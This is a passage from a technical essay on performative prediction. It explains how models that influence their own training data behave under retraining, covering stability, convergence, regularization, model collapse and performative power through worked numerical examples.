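In general, retraining on the latest data cannot be guaranteed to converge faster than the rate in the 2020 theorem. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem in which the distance to the stable point is multiplied by εβ/m each round, which matches that rate. A better guarantee needs either stronger assumptions or a different procedure.

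Their alternative is to keep the data from earlier rounds. Under conditions similar to those for neural networks, training on an equal mix of the last two rounds guarantees convergence up to a threshold of about 1.155 instead of 1, and the stable points stay the same. In a credit simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in a model's loss after deployment, especially early on, and adding more rounds helped less and less. But Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that in the setting of the 2020 theorem, no weighting of past data can reduce the worst-case factor below half of εβ/m.

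The coin example suggests that older data help when retraining overshoots. Mixing data from the last two rounds makes the next model s + b times the average of the last two models. If predictions are strongly self-defeating, with b = −0.9, plain retraining overshoots repeatedly and removes only 10 per cent of the distance to the stable point per round. Averaging damps the swings and removes about a third. With b = 0.25 there are no swings to damp, and averaging slows convergence. After four rounds the averaged model has reached 0.260, whereas plain retraining has reached 0.266.

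### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can lead retraining to a bad model even if nobody reacts to the model. In their example, everyone would repay. One applicant in ten has x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model's score for repayment is θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 0. On complete data the best choice is θ = 0, because any positive θ gives low scores to the applicants with x = −1, who would also repay. But a bank that starts with a positive θ lends only to applicants with x = 1. It sees all of them repay and never sees that the others would too, so the best fit to its records is θ = B, the farthest allowed value from 0.

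Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them within limits. If the chance of repayment changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants, and an accepted applicant has a 60 per cent chance, then a rejected one a unit away has a chance between 45 and 75 per cent. The bank trains on a loss that allows for the worst value in that range. They prove that under the conditions of the 2020 theorem this procedure ends up within κ/(1 − εβ/m) of the true stable point, where κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes cause in one round, but they do not prove that it converges.

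In their lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds, this method came closer to the stable point than any alternative that lacked the missing outcomes. Khorsandi and colleagues' way of reusing old data did almost no better than training on accepted applicants alone. But the method requires the bank to know how quickly the chance of repayment changes. Under a fixed cutoff, the bank cannot learn this from accepted applicants, so it would have to accept some people at random. A reward model's training data has a related gap if people compare only responses that the current language model writes, because nobody judges the responses it has stopped writing.

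### When only part of the data responds

Retraining is more stable when some of the data do not react to the model. In the mixture that Lee and Zrnic study, a share α of the data comes from a source that the model does not affect. This lowers the contraction factor from εβ/m to (1 − α)εβ/m, so with α = 0.5 the population can be twice as sensitive before the guarantee fails. In the coin example, if half of the applicants never react, each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.125θ. Each round then divides the distance to the fixed point by 8 instead of 4, and θ settles at 0.229 instead of 0.267.

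This holds as long as the part of the data that the model doesn't affect stays the same. If that part drifts, the stable point drifts too, and retraining lags behind it. With a contraction factor of 0.5 and a stable point that moves by 0.01 each round, the model may remain as much as 0.02 away from the stable point indefinitely.

Lee and Zrnic simulated both cases with applicants based on credit-card records and measured the total excess loss relative to each round's stable model. In both cases, the outside source did not respond to the model. Drawing a larger share of the data from it reduced the excess loss when the source was fixed, but increased the loss when the source's average features changed at random every round.

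Developers can create a steady share deliberately by adding reference data, which the deployed model did not generate and whose mix they control. But the retrained model may then fit current users less well. Suppose every current applicant reacts to the bank's model, and the bank trains on an equal mix of their records and records from before it used any model. Retraining again settles at 0.229. The model then forecasts a default rate of 72.9 per cent for applicants with patchy records, while the true rate among current applicants is 75.7 per cent.

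### Populations with a memory

So far the population has reacted to each model as if it were the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. They replace the distribution map by a transition map, in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

Brown and colleagues define stability for a model and a distribution together, rather than for a model alone, because the same model may be used on different populations. The pair is stable if the distribution stays the same while the model is in use and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

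One example is gradual adjustment, with d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(θ_t). Each round, a share δ of the data reflects the new model and the rest carries over. If δ = 0.2 in the coin example, retraining removes only 15 per cent of the distance to the stable point per round, compared with 75 per cent when everyone reacts at once. A bank whose model starts at 0.2 moves to 0.21 and then to 0.2185. The last change is only 0.0085, but the stable model is still nearly 0.05 away, so a small change between one model and the next is weak evidence that retraining has settled.

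In another example, several groups learn about a new model at different times, perhaps because some applicants have better access to advice. The slowest group is still responding to a model the bank has already replaced. If there are two equal groups and one responds a round late, the models in the coin example follow the same formula as when a bank mixes the last two rounds of data, so self-fulfilling predictions again settle more slowly.

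Memory can also make retraining diverge. In a third example from Brown and colleagues, every outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the current model, and the loss is squared error. The best fit to the last round is its outcome, so the next model is 1 + 2εθ, compared with 1 + εθ without the memory term εd. Retraining therefore converges only when ε is below 1/2, instead of below 1. At ε = 0.6, the model settles at 2.5 without memory, but with it the model goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing.

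Memory changes a model's eventual effect in only one of the two examples. Under gradual adjustment, a model left in place long enough still leads to the same D(θ) as before, but it takes longer to get there. In the diverging example, each round's effect adds to the last, so if the bank raised θ by 1 and kept it there, outcomes would rise by 0.6 at first but by 1.5 in the end. An ε measured after a single round would badly understate this feedback.

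A developer could wait for the data to stop changing before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that this method also converges under similar conditions, but their bound on the number of rounds is higher than their bound for retraining every round. If the population consists of groups with known delays, the two methods take a similar number of rounds, and waiting requires less training. Waiting also lets the developer see each model's full effect.

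### If the thing that moves is taste

The cases Brown and colleagues have in mind include the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. Farina and Perdomo describe a music platform where listeners' behaviour depends on all the playlists they have ever received, not just the latest. The same could be true of people who read a language model's responses every day and also compare responses to train it.

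In the earlier example of preference shift, the number of people in 100 who prefer response A to response B rose from 75 to 85. If a tenth of the remaining change happens each month, 76 prefer A after one month and 82 after a year. A developer who ran a one-month trial would find a tenth of the full effect and might dismiss it as noise. If the developer replaced the model every month, each set of comparisons would mostly reflect tastes formed under earlier models.

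The convergence results of Brown and colleagues assume that ε is below 1, which implies that each model, if left in place long enough, leads to its own distribution regardless of what came before it. This is reasonable for traffic, where yesterday's jam has little effect on next month's, but it fails if people's tastes do not change back when an old model returns. The population a model ends up with may then depend on the order in which the developer deployed earlier models.

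Farina and Perdomo's result allows for any kind of memory, including this one. If the developer uses an online learning method with a suitable guarantee, such as gradient descent on a convex loss, then the average loss over many rounds is, in expectation, almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data. But both losses are measured on data that already reflect any changes in taste the deployed models caused, so the result places no limit on how far people's tastes have moved.

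## What happens when the model's influence is strong?

The 2020 theorem only guarantees that retraining converges when the data respond weakly to the model. On a large platform the response can be strong. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured it for web search. Over five months, more than 80 people made about 57,000 queries using a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, clicks on that result fell by 42 per cent on average. Moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Adding ads or shopping boxes as well raised the loss to 66 per cent.

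If clicks depended only on what people wanted, the order of the results would not affect them. The experiment measured the immediate effect of rearranging the results, not how clicks respond to predictions over many rounds of retraining, so it does not give a value for ε or b. But the effect seems too large to call a minor disturbance.

Strong influence also makes stable models hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that when εβ/m is above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which has no known efficient algorithm. This is true even with squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. The hard cases have many parameters, each confined to a limited range, that affect one another's data. Hardt avoids this difficulty by assuming a much simpler kind of response.

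### Retraining towards the signal

In Hardt's video example, mentioned earlier, a platform deploys a predictor f that gives each video x a predicted watch time f(x). The average time that people then spend watching the video is

s(x) + b·f(x).

As in the coin example, s is the stable signal, here perhaps the appeal of the video itself, and b is the feedback coefficient.

To retrain, the platform collects watch times under f and looks for new predictions with a low squared error. It also adds a penalty of λ times the squared prediction. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it can choose the prediction a for each video separately. Apart from noise that no prediction can remove, it minimizes

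(a − s(x) − b·f(x))² + λa².

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 + λ)a = s(x) + b·f(x), so the next model is

f_next = (s + b·f)/(1 + λ).

At the fixed point (1 + λ)f = s + b·f, so

f = s/(1 + λ − b).

Each round multiplies the distance to this fixed point by b/(1 + λ), so retraining converges if this factor is between −1 and 1. For any b, a large enough λ brings the factor into that range. The table shows retraining for a video with s = 1, starting from a prediction of 0.

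| b | λ | First four retrained predictions | Fixed point | Distance multiplied each round by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.875, 1.156, 1.367 | 2 | 0.75 |

With b = 1.5 and no penalty, retraining diverges, as it did with the same numbers earlier, and the stable model predicts −2 times the signal. Watch times cannot be negative. For an outcome that can be, such as profit, this model would be perfectly accurate on the data it causes, since 1 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2, but it would rank the items from worst to best.

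With λ = 1, retraining converges to twice the signal and ranks the videos correctly, but the predictions are inaccurate. The platform predicts 2 minutes, and people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Regularization only weakens the feedback here. Its usual purpose, to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample, doesn't apply because the data are unlimited.

Retraining may also change how often people see each video without changing the best prediction for it, as long as no video disappears completely. A video shown less often has less weight in the training loss. With limited data, though, predictions for rarely shown videos would be less reliable.

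The same recursion, without the penalty, applies to yes-or-no outcomes if s + b·f is the log-odds of a yes and the platform trains with the standard logistic loss. With s = 1 and b = 0.5, the probability of a yes is 73 per cent without feedback and 88 per cent at the stable point. Human comparisons between two responses can also take this form.

Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90 per cent on display ranking and 10 per cent on item quality, and concludes that retraining still eventually settles on quality. In the model, s is 0.1 times quality and b is 0.9, so without a penalty the fixed point is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times quality. But each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. If a video of quality 1 starts with a score of 0, and a video of quality 0.5 starts with a score of 1, the platform will promote the worse video until the eleventh retraining, which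 is most of a year if it retrains monthly.

### Three models reveal the feedback

A developer can work out b from any three successive models, f₀, f₁ and f₂, even if retraining diverges. Each change in the model is b/(1 + λ) times the change before it, so

b = (1 + λ)(f₂ − f₁)/(f₁ − f₀).

In the example with b = 1.5 and λ = 1, the first three predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.875. They change by 0.5 and then 0.375, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + λ = 2 gives b = 1.5, and the retraining rule then gives the signal, s = (1 + λ)f₁ − b·f₀ = 1. So a developer could stop after two rounds of retraining and calculate the rest.

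This works only if s and b stay the same during both rounds. Suppose b is 0.5 and there is no penalty, but a holiday raises s from 1 to 1.2 between the first round and the second. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 1.7, and the formula gives b = 0.7, which is 0.2 too high because it includes the holiday's effect. Sampling noise also makes the estimate less reliable, especially late in retraining, because the formula divides by a change that is shrinking towards zero.

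### When some items respond more than others

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of items by their stable signal, but not the numbers themselves. That would be enough for a platform that only needs a ranking. But the conclusion depends on b being the same for every item. If b varies, the fixed point is s(x)/(1 + λ − b(x)), which multiplies items' signals by different factors and can change their ranking.

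An invented example, not one of Hardt's, shows that this can reverse the ranking. Video A has s = 1 and b = 0.2. Video B has a weaker signal, s = 0.8, but responds more to promotion, with b = 0.5, perhaps because people mostly watch it when it starts automatically. With no penalty and a start at 0, the predictions for A are 1, 1.2 and 1.24, and those for B are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. A ranks ahead after the first retraining, ties with B after the second, and falls behind after the third. The predictions settle at 1/0.8 = 1.25 for A and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for B. Both are accurate, because people do watch B for longer once the platform promotes it, but the video with the weaker signal now ranks first.

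Regularization can restore the order. A scores higher than B if 1/(0.8 + λ) is greater than 0.8/(0.5 + λ), which requires λ to be above 0.7. At λ = 1, the scores are 0.556 and 0.533. The closer the two signals are, the larger the penalty has to be. If B's signal were 0.98, λ would have to exceed 14.2, and both scores would be below 0.07. A developer who doesn't know the signals can't tell from the scores whether λ is large enough. Applying the three-model formula to each video separately would be better. It recovers s = 1 for A from 0, 1 and 1.2, and s = 0.8 for B from 0, 0.8 and 1.2.

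*Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2026) studies which penalty is best for predicting outcomes as they would be with no model in use. In its linear regression, each feature has its own feedback coefficient. With plenty of data and uncorrelated features on the same scale, the best λ is roughly the average of these coefficients. If they all equal b, then λ = b gives a fixed point of s/(1 + b − b) = s, the signal itself. If they differ, some error remains, and it grows with their variance. For videos A and B, the average is 0.35, which gives scores of 0.87 and 0.94, so B would still be ahead.

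When data are scarce, the advice can reverse. Cyffers and colleagues proved that stronger self-fulfilling feedback calls for a smaller penalty when there are fewer records than parameters and outcomes are very noisy. They also retrained a model on law-school records with a simulated reaction to the model. As the feedback got stronger, the best penalty rose when each round had 4,000 records and fell when it had 100.

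If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this normalized retraining converges to the direction of the signal for any positive b that is the same for all items, unless the model starts in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal by at most b/(α + b), where α is the overall size of the signal. If b is nine times α, a model that starts at right angles to the signal is within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

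Normalization does not correct unequal feedback, however. If the platform rescales the scores of A and B so that their squares sum to 1, the scores settle at 0.702 for A and 0.712 for B, with B still ahead. In this case, rescaling has the same effect on the ranking as a penalty of about 0.62, slightly less than the 0.7 required.

All of these methods need a part of the outcome that the model does not influence. If s is zero everywhere, a large enough penalty shrinks every prediction to zero. If s is zero everywhere, b = 1 and there is no penalty, people watch each video for exactly as long as the platform predicted, so every model is stable.

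The signal s is anything that affects the outcome independently of the current model. It could be quality, as Hardt suggests, or a misleading thumbnail, or a habit that people formed under an older recommendation system. The signal can also change over time. If it follows the seasons, regularized retraining settles into a yearly cycle instead of a single model.

### Language models trained on generated text

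Developers also train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt treats this as the same kind of loop, with fresh human text as the stable signal. Let P\* be the probabilities of the next word in human text, given the words before it, and P_t the probabilities in model t. If a share g of the next training set comes from model t and the rest is fresh human text, then with unlimited data the next model reproduces the mix exactly:

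P_{t+1} = (1 − g)P\* + g·P_t.

This is the retraining rule again, with a signal of (1 − g)P\* and feedback g. The fixed point is P\*, and each round multiplies the remaining error by g. Suppose a word has a probability of 2 per cent in human text but 10 per cent in the first model. If 90 per cent of each training set is generated (g = 0.9), the probability falls to 2.8 per cent after 22 rounds.

The error can still approach zero if the share of human text does too, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. The error approaches zero if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never falls below half its original size if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

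In practice, developers rarely throw old data away, which slows the correction because each new batch of human text joins an ever larger pool. If a tenth of the text added each round is human, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If developers instead build a new training set each round, with the same tenth of human text, it takes about seven more rounds. If the pool starts as purely human text, there is no error to correct.

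This seems to conflict with warnings about model collapse, the degradation of models that train on generated data. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions and assumptions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They object that many of the best-known results assume that developers delete all earlier data every round, but they still consider the loss of rare kinds of data a real threat.

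Hardt also assumes unlimited data, so a model trained only on its predecessor's output never changes. A real model learns from a finite sample of that output, which may miss rare cases. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues from an experiment that the diversity of such a model eventually vanishes with probability one.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved for linear regression that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can leave an error that more data cannot remove, if the synthetic share stays the same. In the simplest case this error is proportional to the square of the share, so 1 per cent leaves a ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. They also assume that the mismatch between synthetic and real data stays fixed, whereas in Hardt's loop the generated text improves along with the model. *When Does Model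 Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies networks of models that train on one another's output, comes closer to Hardt's view. It finds that collapse depends on contamination from unstable sources, not on synthetic data as such.

### Choosing at random among models

Hardt's formulas do not apply if outcomes jump at a cutoff. A random mixture of models can help in this case, among others. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that approximately stable mixtures exist however the data respond, provided that the loss is convex in the model's parameters and the parameters have a limited range.

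The proof treats stability as a game between a developer, who picks a mixture, and a critic, who picks a rival model. The critic wins the mixture's average loss minus the rival's, both measured on the data that the mixture causes. If the critic had to choose first, the developer could deploy the rival, and the critic would win nothing. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves does not change the value of a game like this one. So even if the developer moves first, some mixture keeps the critic's winnings as close to zero as the developer wants.

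Reducing the critic's gain to exactly zero may be impossible. In one of the paper's examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is 1 + zθ, and the outcome z is −1 if θ is negative and 1 otherwise. Choosing between θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 with equal probability leaves the critic a gain of 0.01, and using values closer to 0 leaves less. But θ = 0 always produces outcomes of 1, and on those outcomes a rival with θ = −1 would have a loss lower by 1.

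Without convexity, even approximate stability can fail. Farina and Perdomo use the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which decreases as the model θ moves away from the outcome z. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and every outcome equals the deployed θ. For any mixture of models, at least one of 0 and 1 is at least 1/2 away from the mixture's average. That model would have had an average loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's on the same outcomes. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee of approximate stability does not cover neural networks.

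The 2026 method is also designed to need few deployments, since a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. With online learning, the number of deployments grows as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the largest gain the developer will leave to a rival model. The new method needs roughly d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters, so it is practical for a model with ten parameters but impractical for one with millions. The data from each deployment show in which direction the loss falls, which lets the developer discard part of the remaining range. At the end, the developer calculates how often to use each model, with no further deployments. Farina and Perdomo proved that for small δ no method can do much better in general.

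If influence is weak enough that εβ/m is at most 1, the developer doesn't have to keep randomizing. Averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture gives a single model that is approximately stable. This result includes the case where εβ/m equals 1, which the 2020 theorem leaves out.

But a stable result may not preserve the signal. Suppose b is 1.5 again, and the platform caps its predictions at 10 minutes instead of penalizing large ones. The prediction for a video with s = 1 rises as in the table until it reaches 10. It stays there because people now watch for 16 minutes and 10 is the closest prediction allowed. Every other video with a positive signal, such as one with s = 0.5, also ends up at 10, so the stable model can't rank these videos against each other.

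## Can the optimal model be found, and does it learn or steer?

Retraining leads at best to a stable model, so it matters how far that model can be from the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable model and any optimal model is at most

2Lε/m,

where ε is the sensitivity, m is the strong convexity constant, and L is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, which is the most that a model's loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

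To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest loss on the data it causes, and the loss curves upwards from that point, so the optimal model's loss on the same data is higher by at least (m/2)d². Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. Its final loss is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the increase. Therefore (m/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and d is at most 2Lε/m.

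In the coin example with b = 0.25, L is 1 and m is 2, so the bound is 0.25. The actual distance, from 0.267 to 0.4, is 0.133. With b = 0.5, the stable model is θ = 0.4. The bound is then 0.5, which doesn't rule out any forecast from 50 to 100 per cent for applicants with patchy records.

### When the stable model is far off

The earlier coin with s = 0 had a stable model that was the worst available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the gap in risk can be as large as one likes, even if the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges. In their example every outcome z equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (m/2)θ². The performative risk is then

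PR(θ) = (m/2 − εβ)θ².

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/m, so θ converges to 0 if ε is below m/β. But if ε is above m/(2β), the performative risk is highest at θ = 0.

Suppose β = m = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ lies between −1 and 1. Starting from θ = 1, three rounds of retraining give θ = 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42, while the performative risk rises from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04. The distance bound is 1.5, but every allowed model is within 1 of the stable one. If θ could lie between −10 and 10, the stable model's risk would be 25 higher than the optimum's.

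### When the risk is convex

A developer could instead try to lower the performative risk directly, in small steps that each reduce it. This reliably leads to the optimum if the risk is convex, because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. As the last example shows, the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex.

Miller and colleagues found a condition, which they call mixture dominance, that can make the performative risk convex. It applies to any two models and any weighted average of them. For any fixed model, the loss on the data that the averaged model causes must be no higher than the same weighted average of its losses on the data that the two original models cause. If the loss is also smooth and strongly convex, the performative risk has a curvature of at least m − 2εβ, so it is convex if ε is at most m/(2β), which is half the limit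 for retraining.

The coin example meets this condition, and the curvature of its performative risk is exactly m − 2εβ = 2 − 4b. If b is above 1/2, the risk curves downwards and the optimum is an extreme forecast.

For some kinds of reaction, the risk is convex no matter how strong the reaction is. Miller and colleagues' example is a forecast of the winning margin in an election, where predicting a large margin discourages people from voting. The margin is

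y = g(x) + μ·θ + noise,

where x contains past polling averages and the vector μ is the strength of the reaction. The model predicts x·θ, so its error is g(x) + (μ − x)·θ + noise. This changes linearly with θ, and the square of a linear expression is always convex. The coin is different because pushing a default rate towards 100 per cent also makes defaults less random, whereas the noise in the election margin stays the same.

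Convexity makes the optimum easier to find but doesn't bring it closer to the stable model. In another of their examples, outcomes average μ whatever the model predicts, but their standard deviation is ε times the prediction θ. The performative risk is convex for every ε. The stable model predicts μ, and the optimal one predicts μ/(1 + ε²). If μ = 10 and ε = 1, the optimal model predicts 5, although the average outcome is still 10. This lower prediction reduces the standard deviation of outcomes from 10 to 5, so the expected squared error is 50 instead of 100, even though the prediction misses the average by 5.

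### The part of the slope that one dataset cannot reveal

To move downhill, a developer needs the slope of the performative risk, which has two parts because θ appears twice. The first part is the change in loss when the model changes and the data stay fixed. The second is the change in loss when the data react and the model stays fixed. If p_θ(z) is the probability density of the data under model θ, the slope is

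∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], where z comes from D(θ).

In the coin example, the first part is 2θ − 2(s + bθ) and the second is −2bθ. At the stable model, θ = 0.267, the first part is zero, so retraining stops. The second is −0.133, so a slightly larger θ would still lower the risk.

The bank can estimate the first part from data collected under the current model. The second part depends on b, which the bank can't work out from a single default rate, because a rate of 76.7 per cent could come from a strong signal with no feedback or a weaker signal with some feedback. To learn b, the bank usually has to deploy different models and compare the results.

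The simplest approach is to treat performative risk as a black box. The developer deploys randomly altered versions of the current model, measures their losses, and moves towards the better ones. According to Miller and colleagues, getting within Δ of the lowest risk this way takes on the order of d²/Δ² records for a model with d parameters, even if the risk is convex. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a million records, ignoring constant factors.

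*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates the second part of the slope separately. Its method, performative gradient descent, assumes that the developer knows the general form of the data distribution, such as a normal distribution, but not how its mean depends on the model. The developer estimates this dependence by dividing the change in the mean between past deployments by the change in the model. The same calculation gives b from three successive models in Hardt's video example.

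A linear loss, zθ, illustrates the benefit of performative gradient descent. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome z averages a₁θ + a₀. If a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, the performative risk is 2θ² + θ, which is lowest at θ = −0.25, where it equals −0.125. Full retraining jumps between −1 and 1. Gradient steps that ignore the effect of θ on z settle at θ = −0.5, where the risk is 0, the same as at θ = 0. Performative gradient descent reaches the optimum.

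The method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is infeasible for a large neural network. As with Hardt's formula, any other change between deployments distorts the estimate. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), the same three researchers extend the method to populations that take time to adapt, and again prove that it converges.

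### Searching without convexity

If the performative risk has several low points, the developer has to explore more widely. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) adapts methods for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against using the best so far. Trying an option in an ordinary bandit problem reveals only that option's payoff, but deploying a model θ produces a dataset on which the developer can measure the loss of any other model θ′. The only unknown is how much the data would shift if θ′ were deployed, and that shift changes the loss of θ′ by at most Lε times the distance between the two models.

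This lets the developer reject some models without deploying them. Suppose the bank has deployed θ = 0.267 in the coin example, with a performative risk of 0.179, and knows that ε is at most 0.25. On the resulting data, θ′ = 0 has a loss of 0.25. The applicants' reaction could lower this by at most 0.25 × 0.267 = 0.067, to 0.183, which is still above 0.179, so θ′ = 0 can't be better. For θ′ = 0.4, the loss on the same data is 0.197, but the reaction could lower it to 0.163, so the bank has to deploy that model to find out whether it is better.

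Jagadeesan and colleagues bound the regret, the total excess risk of all the models deployed compared with always using the optimum. After T deployments it grows at most like

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how many directions the developer has to search and is at most the number of parameters. When people don't react, only √T remains. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. With d = 10, halving the average excess risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. Regret also counts only the developer's loss, and leaves out what happens to the people on whom the developer tries out bad models.

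### Fitting a model of the reaction

A developer who guesses the form of the reaction can learn much faster. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) describes a method in which the developer deploys a range of models at random, fits a formula for how the data respond, and then calculates which model would be optimal if the formula were exactly right. That calculation needs no further deployments.

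The developer's formula will usually be wrong, as in another example with a coin. The prediction is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the true probability of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The developer leaves out the squared term and fits 0.5 + kθ. If μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the fitted k approaches 0.325 as data accumulate, and the method chooses θ = 0.964, which has a performative risk of 0.117. The true optimum is θ = 1, with a risk of 0.100, while retraining settles at θ = 0.736, with a risk of 0.194. Even with the wrong formula, the method achieves most of the possible reduction in risk relative to retraining.

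Lin and Zrnic proved that the excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors: one from using the wrong formula, which more data doesn't remove, and one from having limited data. For a broad class of problems, the second error shrinks like 1/√n with n records, so four times the data halves it. In this example, the bound with unlimited data is 0.15, while the actual excess is 0.017. A developer who doesn't know the true reaction can't calculate the bound.

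Miller and colleagues tested an earlier version of this approach in the credit simulation from 2020. It needed a few thousand records, whereas the black-box search had not fully converged after a million. But they assumed that applicants' features shift in proportion to θ, which is the same formula the simulation used, and real applicants may react differently.

Sometimes a developer can avoid random deployments. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work in which developers train a model on records of past predictions, treating each prediction as one more feature of the person who received it. This can reveal how people react to predictions if, for example, the old model gave only a few distinct scores. The bank can then compare what happened to nearly identical applicants on either side of a boundary between two scores. The method generally fails if the old model's scores varied smoothly with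 the features and had no random component.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also separate two ways in which a new model can achieve a low performative risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the existing data, and lowering it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss when people react to the new model, and lowering the loss through this change is steering.

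Suppose the bank in the coin example replaces the stable model, θ = 0.267, with the optimal one, θ = 0.4. The loss rises by 0.018 on the existing data, then falls by 0.027 when the applicants react, so the whole gain comes from steering. The same is true of any move from a stable model to a better one, because a stable model already fits its own data best.

How much a firm can gain this way depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this. Let z(u) be the data of user u as things are, and z_f(u) the data of the same user if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new predictor. The firm's performative power is

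P = sup over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

the largest average change that any available action would cause. The investigator chooses which data to include and how to measure distance. For a video platform, z(u) might be the hours that a viewer spends on radical content. The search-engine experiment described earlier was an attempt to measure power of this kind.

In the coin example, suppose the bank uses the stable model and could switch to any θ between 0 and 0.5. Switching to θ = 0 would have the largest effect, changing the outcomes of 6.7 per cent of applicants, so the bank's power is 0.067. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's gain from optimizing performative risk instead of fitting existing data is at most its power times a constant that depends on the loss, so a firm with no power can only learn. Because this is an upper limit, a firm with a lot of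 power may still gain little from using it.

They also studied what gives a firm power, in a model where people change their features to get better predictions. A monopoly has the most power, because users will accept any burden that doesn't exceed the value of the service. A firm has more power if it can treat each user differently. Two firms with identical services have none, since users can switch. This last result resembles a classic one about price competition and is just as idealized, since few platforms have a perfect substitute.

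### What the optimum does to a population

In *Performative Power*, Hardt and colleagues warn that a platform might steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict and make money from. It could reward creators whose videos are all alike, or recommend addictive content. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect in the simple case of one forecast of a yes-or-no outcome.

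One of their examples is a company that publishes an estimate of how often its drug works. Belief in the drug helps patients recover, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the drug would work for 60 per cent of patients, and the actual success rate is 0.3 times the forecast plus 0.7 times 60 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent is accurate and leaves the success rate at 60 per cent. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 67.5 per cent, which raises the success rate to 62.25 per cent. The company overstates the success rate by 5.25 points to lower its expected squared error from 0.240 to 0.238. If the forecast had a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.3, the optimal forecast would be 100 per cent, and the drug would work for 78 per cent of patients.

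Whether this is bad depends on one's goals. More patients recover, but Tsoy and colleagues point out that exaggerated forecasts may make it harder to find the most effective drug on the market.

The comparison changes if forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose road A is the less busy of two roads 60 per cent of the time without forecasts, and drivers react to forecasts as strongly as the patients but in the opposite direction. An app that ignores this reaction forecasts 60 per cent, which lowers the true figure to 54 per cent. The optimal forecast is 54.4 per cent, which leads to a true figure of 55.7 per cent. The optimal forecast is therefore more accurate and changes drivers' behaviour less. So a developer who only fits a model to past data may still influence what people do.

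### Changing people makes them harder to learn about

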